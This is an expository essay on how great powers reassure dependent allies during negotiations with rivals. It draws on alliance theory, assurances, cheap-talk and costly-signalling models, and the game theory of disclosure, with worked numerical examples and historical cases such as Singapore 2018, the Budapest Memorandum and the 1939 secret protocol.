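# Reassuring third states about a great power's commitments: promises and verifiable disclosure

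## Why do third states fear being traded away, and what can they be offered?

Many states depend on a far stronger state for their security, as South Korea, Japan and most European members of NATO depend on the United States. When the stronger state negotiates with an adversary, the weaker one often has no place in the talks and may fear that its protector will bargain its security away. The protector can promise not to do this. It can also offer verifiable disclosure, which means releasing evidence that the weaker state, or someone it trusts, can check. Experience with both methods comes mostly from alliances and arms control, but states that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice, because their systems will affect countries that had no part in building them.

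The problem involves three parties. The great power is the state whose commitment is in doubt. The rival is the state with which the great power may strike a deal. The third state is not part of that deal, but its security depends on what the great power does. These terms describe roles in a negotiation, so even a fairly weak state can be the rival if it is dangerous enough to bargain with.

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, helped bring President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un together for their 2018 meeting in Singapore. But Ko (2026) recounts in *Alliance Dilemmas Under the Trump Administration* that the core negotiations then ran between Washington and Pyongyang alone. Trump called the joint exercises of American and South Korean forces "war games" and announced their suspension without consulting Seoul. The exercises served South Korea's defense against North Korea, the state with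 which Trump was now bargaining over them. The episode became known as "Korea passing." Ko traces it partly to a difference of aims, since Seoul saw better relations with the North as the way to achieve denuclearization, while Washington wanted denuclearization first. Seoul would have found it hard to tell this difference of aims from betrayal.

Richard Nixon's opening to China had unsettled more governments. On Guam in 1969, Nixon said that the United States would keep its treaty commitments in Asia but expected its allies to do more for themselves. The speech caused anxiety, but according to *America's Alliances After Trump* (2021), it was the unexpected rapprochement with China, and later the fall of Saigon, that sped up the rethinking among Asian leaders. Meanwhile, the administration prepared to bring home about 20,000 troops from South Korea, 17,000 from Japan and 16,000 from Thailand.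 Nixon had not withdrawn his promise to keep the treaty commitments, but his allies were judging it by what he did.

### Abandonment and entrapment

The standard account of such fears is Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), which builds a theory of alliances around abandonment and entrapment, two terms from Michael Mandelbaum's work on nuclear strategy. Abandonment happens when an ally leaves the alliance or withholds the support its partner expected. Entrapment happens when a state with little or no interest in an ally's conflict gets drawn into it. Backing an ally firmly gives it less reason to leave but may embolden it to pick a fight, while holding back lowers the risk of an unwanted war but raises the risk that the ally will seek other partners.

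Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that the weaker partner in an alliance fears both abandonment and entrapment more than the stronger partner does. It has few alternative protectors if its ally leaves, and little control over an ally that turns reckless. Scholars usually associate the fear of abandonment with the weaker partner and the fear of entrapment with the stronger. A strong state worries more about entrapment than abandonment mainly because it has little reason to worry about abandonment.

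Which fear dominates depends largely on how the great power treats the rival. In Snyder's theory, every state also has to choose between firmness and conciliation toward its adversary, and the choice affects the alliance. Threats against the rival may drag the third state into a war, whereas an agreement with the rival raises the prospect of abandonment, partly because an ally is worth most while the adversary looks dangerous, so a successful deal lowers the great power's need for the third state. The great power may also concede the third state's interests to get the deal, as happened in Singapore with the exercises. Because the third state is absent from the negotiations, it cannot rule out a side deal, meaning an undertaking that the great power and the rival both keep from it.

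Some allies want the great power to make concessions. Peh and colleagues note that during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed Washington to make the Chinese Nationalists give up disputed islands off the mainland coast, because they feared a war over them. Taiwan's government would have considered this concession abandonment, but for the three allies it eased the fear of entrapment. In *What Allies Want*, Henry (2020) therefore reconsiders the common claim that abandoning Taiwan would wreck US alliances with Japan and South Korea.

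Allies can sometimes stop a deal by making the great power afraid of losing them. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany. Snyder writes that Grey did little to conciliate Germany because he feared that France and Russia would desert him if he tried. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such problem in the Cold War, when their allies had nowhere else to go. A third state therefore has the least power to prevent a bargain when it depends most on the great power.

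The great power may prefer to leave its ally in some doubt, because the threat of abandonment gives it leverage. An ally that feels safe may spend less on its own defense, or take risks in the belief that its protector will rescue it. In *Promises under Pressure*, Blankenship (2018) defines reassurance as what a protector does to convince an ally that help will come if another state attacks. He argues that protectors reassure when the ally could plausibly do without them, for example by building nuclear weapons or finding another partner. This makes silence hard for the third state to interpret. A protector that declines to repeat its commitment may be preparing to leave, or it may only be bargaining over defense spending.

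### Assurances, positive and negative

Promises about security have a literature of their own, though a thin one. In 2010 Jeffrey Knopf, then at the US Naval Postgraduate School, called them perhaps the least studied of all the means by which states try to influence one another. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, defines assurances as attempts by one or more states to convince others that the senders will neither cause harm to the recipients' security nor allow it. He then separates several uses of the word:

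- In deterrence, an assurance is the unspoken other half of a threat. Knopf cites the economist Thomas Schelling, for whom "one more step and I shoot" works only if the target believes that stopping will spare it.
- In alliances, an assurance tells a friend that the protector will honor its commitments. The administration of George W. Bush made this an explicit goal of American defense strategy in 2001.
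- Reassurance, in Knopf's narrower use of the term, tries to persuade another state, often an adversary, that the sender has no aggressive intentions toward it. Blankenship uses the same word for the comforting of allies.
- Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons have sought assurances in return for staying without them.

In all these uses, assurances can be positive or negative. A positive assurance is a pledge to aid the recipient if someone else threatens or attacks it. A negative assurance is a pledge that the sender will not itself threaten or attack the recipient. During great-power talks, a third state wants its protector to promise not to trade it away. That promise meets Knopf's general definition but fits neither class neatly, because the protector is promising to refrain from a bargain. It has no thought of attacking, and nobody has yet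 called on it to help.

The two kinds of assurance can also conflict when they go to different states, because what reassures one may worry the other. Knopf (2009), in *Security Assurances and Nonproliferation*, reports on a workshop where two Korea specialists observed that American promises to defend the South and not to attack the North can work against each other.

A state that receives an assurance may not believe it. The book *Atomic Assurance* opens with a 1977 meeting in Seoul, where a South Korean nuclear scientist proposed that the United States extend its nuclear umbrella to his country, as it already had to Japan. The American ambassador thought the request was nonsensical because he believed the umbrella already covered South Korea. Knopf's workshop likewise found across its cases that states with serious security worries were the most likely to seek assurances and the hardest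 to convince.

### Assurance and guarantee: the Budapest Memorandum

Diplomats often distinguish a guarantee, which in American usage implies a duty to defend the recipient by force, from an assurance, which may require much less. Neither word has a fixed definition in international law, so what a state must do depends on the wording of each undertaking.

The best-known example is the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave negative assurances, promising to respect its independence and borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. Their positive commitments were slight. They would seek action in the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and would consult if questions arose about the commitments.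 American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text to avoid implying a commitment like the one to NATO allies, but the Ukrainian text uses the word for "guarantees".

Russia broke its pledge when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. The memorandum did not oblige Britain or the United States to send troops. Five years before the seizure of Crimea, at Knopf's workshop, Sherman Garnett of Michigan State University had concluded that the assurances played a major role in persuading Ukraine to disarm, though only as part of a larger package of diplomacy and economic incentives. He may well be right, but his conclusion concerns how the assurances served the states that wanted Ukraine to disarm, not how well they protected Ukraine.

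A guarantee leaves room for discretion too. Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which Rubin (2026) quotes in *High, Dry and Allied*, requires each member to assist an ally under attack but lets it choose how, by taking "such action as it deems necessary."

### What the great power can offer

A great power can offer a third state anything from a private assurance to a place in the proceedings. The weakest offer is a private assurance, in which a leader or envoy tells the third state's government in confidence that it has nothing to fear. Such assurances can matter. Many people believed that Sweden had received a secret American guarantee during the Cold War, but Knopf reports that Thomas Jonter of Stockholm University searched the archives and found no evidence of an official one. Jonter thought that informal suggestions from American to Swedish officers may have given Stockholm reason to believe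 in American protection, and that this was one of several influences on its decision to join the NPT. But a private assurance gives the third state little to hold the great power to, and the great power can still tell its rival something different.

A government that breaks a public promise may lose reputation abroad and standing at home. For this reason, Knopf hypothesizes that public declarations work better than private ones, and that legally binding commitments work better than declarations. The cases at the 2009 workshop gave some support to several of his hypotheses but did not consistently support any of them. Bruno Tertrais, who had surveyed nearly every country that ever considered a nuclear weapons program, told the same workshop that defense pacts with a nuclear umbrella had dissuaded allies from building the bomb, whereas vague or multilateral promises of help made little difference.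 But an alliance treaty is still a promise, and the third state can't learn from it what its protector has said to the rival.

Letting the third state read the agreement between the great power and the rival goes further, because it can judge the wording for itself. An independent check goes further still, with inspectors or auditors who answer to neither power confirming that both are doing what the text requires. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do comparable work when they verify that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and some participants at Knopf's workshop wondered whether the agency's safeguards might themselves count as a kind of security assurance. The strongest option is to give the third state a right to send its own inspectors or take part in the talks. Allied governments have a similar role in alliance planning through NATO's Nuclear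 Planning Group, where they discuss nuclear policy with the United States. Seoul had no such role in the core negotiations of 2018.

This order reflects how much the third state can verify without taking the great power's word, not how safe the state would be. American troops stationed in a country may protect it better than a complete set of documents would, and Knopf lists forward deployment among the factors likely to make an assurance effective.

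### Three questions

A third state in this position wants to know what the great power and the rival have agreed, what they are doing now, and what the great power will do later, when keeping its word has become harder. This division, which neither Snyder nor Knopf makes, is this reference's own, as is the ranking of offers. It separates the doubts that evidence can remove from those it cannot.

Evidence can directly show a third state what the two powers have agreed, because an agreement leaves a text and a record of negotiation. The difficulty is knowing whether the third state has seen everything, and what it should infer when the great power withholds something. The third state can also observe present conduct, such as troops, exercises and arms deliveries. Once the 2018 exercises had stopped, for example, Seoul did not need Washington's word for it.

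No document or inspection, however, can reveal what a great power will do later, because nobody has made that decision yet. Rubin writes that nobody can enforce agreements between states and that even close allies can never fully know each other's intentions. The third state therefore has to reason from incentives and constraints, such as what the great power would lose by deserting it and whether the great power has acted to increase that loss. Cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true and that the listener cannot check, helps little with this. A costly signal, an act that would cost a protector too much if it planned to leave, is more useful.

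Ukraine knew what the parties had agreed in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum because it had negotiated and signed it. But Kyiv would not have learned from a closer reading what Moscow would do twenty years later, or how far Washington and London would go in response.

A great power's current deployments still give some evidence of what it will do later, because they make some choices easier and others harder. At the 2009 workshop, Christopher Twomey, a colleague of Knopf's, pointed to the movement of American troops away from the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Knopf records him as saying that such a step might have as much impact as a formal assurance in words.

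## When does a promise carry information?

A third state learns something from its protector's promise only if a protector that meant to break the promise would have been less likely to make it. Promises made during great-power talks are often uninformative, because a great power that is trading away its ally's interests has at least as much reason to promise loyalty as one that isn't.

Suppose the third state thinks there is a 70% chance that its protector is faithful, meaning that the protector would not trade away the third state's security even if nobody could find out. The third state will hedge, perhaps by buying weapons or seeking another partner, unless it is at least 80% sure that the protector is faithful. This threshold makes sense if hedging does a fifth as much harm as abandonment would do to an unprepared state. The great power then says that there is no deal.

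Of 100 great powers in this position, 70 would be faithful and would make the promise truthfully. The other 30 would make it to keep the third state calm while they bargained. Because all 100 make the same promise, the third state still puts the chance that the great power is faithful at 70%, and it hedges anyway. This also hurts a faithful great power, because its true promise doesn't reassure the third state.

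The denial would carry information if some of the unfaithful great powers declined to make it. If a fraction r of them makes it, the chance that the speaker is faithful is, by Bayes' rule, 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3r). This reaches 80% once r falls to about 58%, so at least 13 of the 30 unfaithful powers would have to decline. But they lose nothing by making a bare denial, so if it could reassure the third state, all 30 would make it.

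### How far shared interests go

Cheap talk can still inform when the two sides want partly the same thing. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows a fact that the receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that determines how well both of them do. The paper proves that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. The message is true but coarse, and it can convey more as the two sides' preferences move closer. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a sender with the same preferences as the receiver can reveal everything, while a sender with exactly opposed preferences can reveal nothing useful.

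Suppose the danger facing a third state lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the great power knows the true value. The third state wants its hedging to match the danger. The great power wants 0.1 less hedging than that, perhaps because a rearming ally complicates its talks with the rival. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the level it wants. The great power can then make at most two believable statements, that the danger is below 0.7 or that it is above. The third state responds to the first by hedging at 0.35 and to the second by hedging at 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. The great power switches statements at a danger of 0.7 because it would then like hedging of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. If the difference between the levels of hedging the two sides want grows to 0.25 or more, nothing the great power says will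 change what the third state does.

In this example, "the danger is high" means a level between 0.7 and 1, while "the danger is low" could mean anything from 0 to 0.7. A third state can therefore learn more from a warning than from a reassurance when its protector prefers it to stay calm.

The denial in the first example does not convey even this much, because both kinds of great power want the third state not to hedge, whatever the truth. In the graded example, a great power that sees real danger wants its ally to prepare for it, which gives it a reason to be honest. So a third state deciding how much to trust its protector's words should ask whether the protector would want it to be prepared if the danger were real. A great power that plans to leave but wants its old ally to survive may tell it to prepare, but one that needs the ally to stay weak until the deal is done will not.

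### Four ways to make a promise costly

When a great power's words alone are not believable, its leaders can back them in two ways, according to *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997). They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, which Fearon attributed to the reaction of audiences at home. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset that they cannot recover, for example by mobilizing troops.

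Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Combining these differences gives four types, two of them new. Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will incur in the future whatever happens. Reducible costs are costs that the sender incurs in advance but can offset later by keeping its word.

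Most real signals combine several types of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek cites $384 million for fitting out existing European airbases to hold nuclear weapons, and estimates very roughly that maintaining one such base costs $260 million a year. Reducible costs are easier to overlook. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also said that the families of American personnel were leaving the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev saw that report shortly before he decided to propose a settlement. Both steps lowered the human cost of fighting a battle, though neither would have helped the United States win one.

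Quek tested all four types on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about a country that had threatened war over territory and attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, where 10 meant "extremely costly." They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Example | Average rating at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
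|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building a base | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A pledge that voters would punish a leader for breaking | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment | Later | No | Running the base for years | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the sender offsets the cost by keeping its word | Evacuating civilians before a possible war | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

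A small cost raised credibility only when it was reducible. Small costs of the other three types did no better than no cost, perhaps because choosing a low-cost signal suggests that the sender would not accept a high cost. Large sunk costs and large tied-hands costs raised credibility, but the evidence for installment costs was weak. The ratings are best compared within each row, because even the costless threats scored from 3.11 to 4.45, depending on how Quek described the type. The participants were judging a threat to fight, whereas a third state has to judge a promise not to sell it out. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a related survey in which sunk costs and tied hands also affected how members of Israel's parliament judged resolve.

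The four types are not equally useful to a third state that fears a side deal, because only tied hands penalize the betrayal itself. A sunk cost shows that the great power cared about the alliance when it incurred the cost, but gives it no reason to stay afterward. The third state can watch installment costs year by year, but the great power can stop incurring them, and Quek notes that a sender may need to tie its hands as well before anyone believes it will continue. Reducible costs lower the burden of defending the third state, but don't reduce what the great power would gain by trading it away. A deployment can even become something to trade, as the joint exercises in South Korea did in 2018.

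Whatever the type, the cost has to fall on a sender that is lying. An honest sender may pay little or nothing. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, uses this principle to argue that it is harder for a state to show good intentions than to show that it is willing to fight. He has in mind mainly states that might become enemies, but his reasons carry over to allies fairly well:

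- States often cooperate because others constrain them, so their good behavior today says little about what they will do once the constraint is gone. Yoder applies this to rising powers. A great power that settles with its rival is in a similar position, because it needs its ally less afterward.
- Honest states may hesitate to send a cooperative signal because it would leave them more vulnerable. A faithful protector might keep its troops out of an ally's territory for fear of entrapment, and so look the same as an unfaithful one.
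- The receiver may not know which issue a signal is about. A great power could be generous to a third state on trade and present this as proof of loyalty on defense.

Yoder adds that a state has reason to reassure another only if the second can protect itself in ways that hurt the first. This fits Blankenship's finding about allies. It also means that the third states with the fewest alternatives may be the least likely to get a costly signal, even though they need one most.

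### The chance of exposure and the size of the penalty

Tying hands works only if others can find out about a breach. Let G be what the great power gains by trading its ally away, p the chance that the trade is discovered, and L the loss it then suffers in allies, votes or reputation. The promise binds when p × L is greater than G.

If a great power would gain 10 by breaking a promise and has a 20% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter it. If inspectors or open records raise the chance of exposure to 90%, a penalty of just over 11 is enough. Few governments can threaten a great power with a loss five times its gain, but threatening a loss slightly larger than the gain is more realistic. Checking therefore strengthens a promise by making it likely that a betrayal will have consequences. A third state does not have to choose between the two, since the promise defines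 what would count as a betrayal.

The calculation assumes that the great power keeps its gain even after the trade is exposed. If exposure comes early enough for the third state or others to block the deal, the great power loses the gain too, and the promise binds when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × G. The penalty then needs to exceed 40 when the chance of exposure is 20%, and only about 1.1 when it is 90%. Early exposure therefore nearly removes the need for a penalty when exposure is likely, but makes little difference when it is unlikely.

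This also changes the third state's decision about hedging. Suppose the third state that is 70% confident in its protector knows only that an unfaithful protector's gain from a deal is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 30. The penalty for exposure is 20, and the great power keeps its gain. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 4, which deters about 13% of unfaithful great powers. The third state's chance of being safe rises from 70% to 74%, so it still hedges. With a 90% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 18, which deters 60% of them and raises the chance of being safe to 88%. The third state can now stop hedging. It knows no more about its protector's character than before, but it is more confident of being safe because the expected penalty exceeds the gain for most unfaithful protectors.

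Checking cannot help if the penalty is too small. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 8, a great power that keeps its gain will make the trade even if everyone is certain to find out. A third state with nowhere else to go may well be in this position, because leaving its protector would hurt it more than it would hurt the protector. The penalty would then have to come from voters or from other allies, and some allies may welcome the deal, as Australia and Canada would have welcomed concessions over the Chinese islands in 1955.

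Vague wording has a similar effect. If an inspector is 90% likely to uncover what the great power did, but there is only an even chance that others will agree it broke its promise, the effective chance of exposure falls to 45% and the necessary penalty doubles to about 22.

There is also some doubt about how much audiences at home punish leaders. Quek cites a 2012 study in which the historian Marc Trachtenberg looked at a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that such punishment played a crucial part in any of them. Trachtenberg studied threats between great powers, so the finding does not show that voters would forgive the betrayal of an ally. But it gives a third state reason not to assume a large penalty just because its protector made the promise in public.

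### The case for words

Some theorists think words can be credible even without such a penalty. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) argues that a promise of support can be credible because a false one can lead an ally into disaster. A great power (Trager's "Third Party") announces whether it would fight on the side of a third state (its "Protégé") in a dispute with the rival. If the third state expects support, it demands more, and war becomes more likely. A great power that prefers the status quo to seeing its ally fight alone therefore has a reason not to promise help it will not give. In Trager's account, emboldening an ally, which most writers on alliances treat as a drawback, makes some commitments credible.

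In Trager's illustration of his model, the third state holds 70% of what is in dispute, and with the great power's help it would have a 75% chance of winning a war for all of it. Suppose its chance of winning alone is 20%, and there is an even chance that the rival will fight if the third state demands everything. The great power wants the third state to have as much as possible, so it values the status quo at 0.7.

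If the great power is unwilling to fight and admits it, the third state makes no new demand and the great power keeps its 0.7. If it bluffs, the rival is equally likely to give in, which is worth 1 to the great power, or to fight the third state alone, which is worth 0.2. The bluff is therefore worth 0.6 on average, so the great power does better by admitting that it is unwilling. A great power that is willing to fight, though fighting would lower its payoff by 0.2, can expect 0.775 from promising support, so it makes the promise, and everyone who hears it can believe it.

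The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the third state could win alone half the time, the bluff would be worth 0.75 and every great power would promise support. The same happens if the rival is only 20% likely to fight, because the bluff is then worth 0.84. If the rival is 80% likely to fight, even a great power that would join the war prefers to say nothing. And if the great power is so strong that the rival would give up everything rather than face it, a promise of support brings no risk of war, so any great power could safely make it.

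Trager's examples show how closely the interests of the two allies have to match. If Belgium faced an invasion, Britain might want it to resist even without immediate British help, because the invader could go on to attack Britain from Belgian soil. Britain would therefore have a reason to promise Belgium help falsely. In 1938, Trager argues, Czechoslovakia would have fought for the Sudetenland if Britain and France had committed to defending it, and neither wanted Czechoslovakia to fight alone. Germany might therefore have learned a good deal about their resolve from such a commitment.

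This offers only limited reassurance to a third state that worries about a side deal. The argument requires that the great power would suffer if its ally acted on a false promise, and a great power that has decided to trade its ally away may no longer care. The promise also has to encourage the third state to take risks, whereas "there is no deal" mostly encourages it to do nothing. Finally, most defensive alliances promise roughly that the great power will defend the third state if the rival attacks, but only if the third state has left the status quo alone. Trager finds that in his model no statement can convince the others of this.

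Whether a promise carries information may also depend on who else hears it. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to more than one receiver and found that a sender can sometimes inform its listeners in public even when it could not do so in private. A great power that has promised its rival to drop an ally can safely deny this to the ally in private. If it denies it in public, the rival hears it too, and may suspect that the great power is backing out. But this helps the ally only if the rival takes the public statement seriously. A rival that expects a cover story, and may even have helped to draft it, will ignore it.

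In *Costly Concealment* (2022), Yoder and Spaniel argue that a government pretending to cooperate while planning to exploit another state risks being discovered and punished, because many people and offices must communicate about the plan. The government can lower this risk by monitoring its staff and restricting who may talk to whom, but these measures make the policy worse. They conclude that when a government finds it hard to hide its internal communications, the absence of any sign of hostility is credible evidence of good intentions. Their case study is Germany's attempts to reassure other powers during the crisis of July 1914.

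Their argument can be added to the calculation above. If the penalty is 50 and the chance of exposure is 20%, a great power that betrays its promise loses 10 on average. If it can halve the chance of exposure by accepting a policy worth 3 less to it, it loses 8 instead: 5 from the penalty, on average, and 3 from the worse policy. Secrecy lowers the expected loss, but a great power that stood to gain less than 8 from betrayal would still keep its promise.

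The reasoning works best when a betrayal takes many people to carry out. Moving an army or rewriting a defense plan involves thousands, and an ally with officers in the same headquarters would probably notice. A side deal might involve only two leaders and their interpreters. A third state can therefore be somewhat reassured by seeing no preparations to withdraw troops, but much less by hearing no rumors of a secret understanding. The third state also needs a way to punish the great power for a betrayal it notices, and a dependent ally may not have one.

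Private statements sometimes inform even when none of these mechanisms is obvious. Trager's earlier article, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), discusses a case in which Germany conveyed its position to Russia through diplomatic channels and in noncommittal language. German leaders had not staked their reputation at home, and their statements carried no explicit cost. As Trager notes, most theories imply that Russia should have learned nothing from them. But Germany had to take Russia's response into account, and a great power does not have to do that for every third state.

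A secret promise may even be credible because it could leak. The same arithmetic fits the idea in the title of Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article on secret reassurance, *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*. Suppose a great power secretly promises a third state never to give way on an issue, and the rival would break off talks if it learned of the promise. With a 30% chance of a leak, a great power that expects to gain 10 from the talks risks an average loss of 3, while one that expects to gain only 4 risks 1.2. If calming the third state is worth 2 to each of them, only the second will make the promise. The third state can then infer that the great power is not counting on a large bargain with the rival.

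For a secret promise to carry information, the great power has to believe that the third state or someone else might reveal it. The third state may be reluctant to, since publicity could destroy the commitment it depends on. It also needs evidence, because the great power can deny a promise that was only spoken, and the rival may believe the denial. A signed letter therefore puts the great power at more risk than a conversation does.

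The same logic can work against the third state. A great power can secretly promise its rival something that would outrage its ally, and the rival may trust the promise because a leak would do the great power so much damage. The more the great power values its alliances, the more it risks by making such a promise, and the more reason the rival has to believe it.

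## When does evidence persuade, and what does withholding it imply?

A third state that suspects its protector of secretly promising something to the rival can ask for the text of any agreement between the two powers. If the protector hands it over, the third state can judge the terms. It can also learn from a refusal. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a proof that, under certain conditions, a refusal reveals as much as the text would have.

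In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterward. If he says a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number.

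### How silence gives the answer away

Suppose a deal between the great power and the rival would harm a third state by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the third state considers all five levels equally likely. The great power has the text of the deal and wants the third state to think the harm is small. It can release the text or stay silent, but it cannot forge it.

If the great power stays silent, the third state at first estimates the deal's harm at 2, the average of the five possible levels (0 to 4). A great power whose deal does a harm of 0 or 1 would look better if it released the text, so it does. The third state can work this out, so it rules out 0 and 1 when no text is released, and its estimate rises to 3. A great power whose deal does a harm of 2 then has a reason to disclose too, and so on.

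| Harm of the deals still secret | What silence suggests | Who now does better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | Powers with a harm of 0 or 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | Powers with a harm of 2 |
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | Powers with a harm of 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Nobody |

Only the great power with the worst deal stays silent, so the third state knows from its silence what the text contains. Economists call this process unraveling. Both sides can reason through all the steps before anyone speaks, so it does not have to happen over time. Grossman also stresses that buyers need no experience of the seller, which matters to a third state that may face such a deal once in a generation.

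Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves the result without going step by step. In the example, the great power can always release everything, so the third state never ends up thinking the deal is worse than it is. But a third state that reasons correctly must be right on average over all the deals it might face. It therefore can never think a deal is better than it is either, because no errors in the other direction would offset that one.

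The argument also applies to partial disclosure. If the great power releases a redacted text that proves only that the harm is no more than 3, the third state should assume the harm is 3. Milgrom also considers a case where the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller then shows his best items, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, if a third state has time to study only three of a deal's ten annexes and the great power chooses which three, the third state should expect each of the other seven to be at least as harmful as the worst of those three.

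Unraveling depends on several conditions:

- The third state knows that the great power has the evidence.
- Nobody can forge the evidence, and it is specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A clause that fixes troop numbers is like the diamond's weight, while an assurance that the deal "respects our allies' interests" is like the doctor's claim.
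- Disclosure costs the great power little.
- The third state draws the inference and acts on it. If it takes silence at face value and keeps its estimate at 2, powers with a harm of 3 or 4 gain by saying nothing.

The models also assume that the sender wants to look as good as possible. Milgrom's salesman, for example, earns a commission that rises with sales. But a protector that prefers to keep a third state anxious might withhold a harmless text, and the third state would then be wrong to assume the worst. Before drawing strong conclusions from a refusal, a third state should ask whether its protector would benefit from reassuring it.

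For a dependent ally, the hardest condition to meet may be acting on what it infers from withheld evidence. A third state with no other protector may conclude that the deal is bad and still change nothing, whereas a buyer who distrusts a salesman can refuse to buy. If the great power expects this, it has little reason to disclose the evidence.

### When there may be nothing to show

Companies withhold a good deal of information, although the theory implies that they should disclose it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye 1985) asks why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. The answer now associated with the paper is that investors cannot be sure the manager has anything to disclose.

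A third state is often just as unsure whether the great power has anything it can release. The two powers may have reached only an oral understanding, or the rival may have a veto over publication. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the great power has nothing it can release, regardless of how harmful the deal is. Of 100 great powers, 50 must then stay silent, and their deals do an average harm of 2. The other 50 have a text they can release, with ten at each level of harm.

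Powers with a harm of 0, 1 or 2 release their text. The 20 with a harm of 3 or 4 stay silent and can't be told apart from the 50 that have nothing to show. The average harm of all 70 silent powers is (50 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 10 × 4) / 70, or about 2.4. No power would gain by changing its choice, because releasing the text makes a power with a harm of 2 look better than that average and a power with a harm of 3 look worse.

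Unraveling therefore stops partway. A great power with the worst possible deal now faces a suspicion of 2.4 instead of 4. The third state knows that two in every seven silent powers are hiding something, but it can't tell which ones, so it thinks slightly worse of the powers with nothing to release than it otherwise would.

A great power can hide more when it can plausibly claim to have nothing to release. If the chance that it has nothing to release falls below one in six, a power whose deal has a harm of 3 will also disclose. At 10%, only the worst deals stay hidden, and a third state that hears nothing should expect a harm of about 3.3. A third state can therefore gain a lot by removing excuses for silence before the talks begin. It could ask its protector to keep a written record of every meeting and to get the rival to agree at the outset that allies will see the text.

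Sometimes the excuse for withholding evidence is that it might have been inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller who tests a product and occasionally gets an inconclusive result. A seller who learns that the product is poor says nothing, and buyers think the test may have been inconclusive. A great power could likewise withhold an unfavorable inspection report, and third states would think the report may have been ambiguous.

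The unraveling can also stop if disclosure is itself damaging. Suppose again that every great power has a text, but that releasing it does as much damage as 1.25 points of extra suspicion, perhaps because it exposes military plans. Powers with a harm of 0 or 1 still disclose. A power with a harm of 2 would face a total of 3.25 if it disclosed but a suspicion of only 3 if it didn't, so it stays silent along with the worse ones. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye explains why managers disclose selectively by considering information whose release lowers a firm's own cash flows. When disclosure is damaging in this way, silence is still bad news for the third state, but it no longer implies the worst deal.

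### A genuine text cannot prove that it is the only one

A great power that releases a genuine text shows what that text contains, but not that there is no second text or that the leaders made no further promise in conversation. A government can prove that a document exists by producing it, but it has nothing comparable to produce when a document does not exist. The claim that the disclosure is complete therefore needs separate support.

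Milgrom saw that his result depended on the buyer being able, in effect, to verify statements like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a seller who holds an unknown number of pieces of data, but did not do so himself. The third state that has read three of the ten annexes faces the same limit, because it can draw conclusions about the other seven only if it knows that there are ten.

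In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union published a non-aggression treaty but kept secret a protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. The published treaty was genuine, so the Polish government could have verified every signature on it without learning of the protocol. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was also public, but some of the arrangements between Iran and the inspectors were confidential.

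Suppose the text shown to a third state would cause it 1 unit of harm, and the third state thinks there is a 20% chance of a side letter that would add 3 more. It should then expect 1.6 units of harm. If great powers would release the same main text whether or not they had a side letter, checking that text carefully won't change the estimate. A great power that expects to show its agreement also has a reason to move the harmful terms into a side letter.

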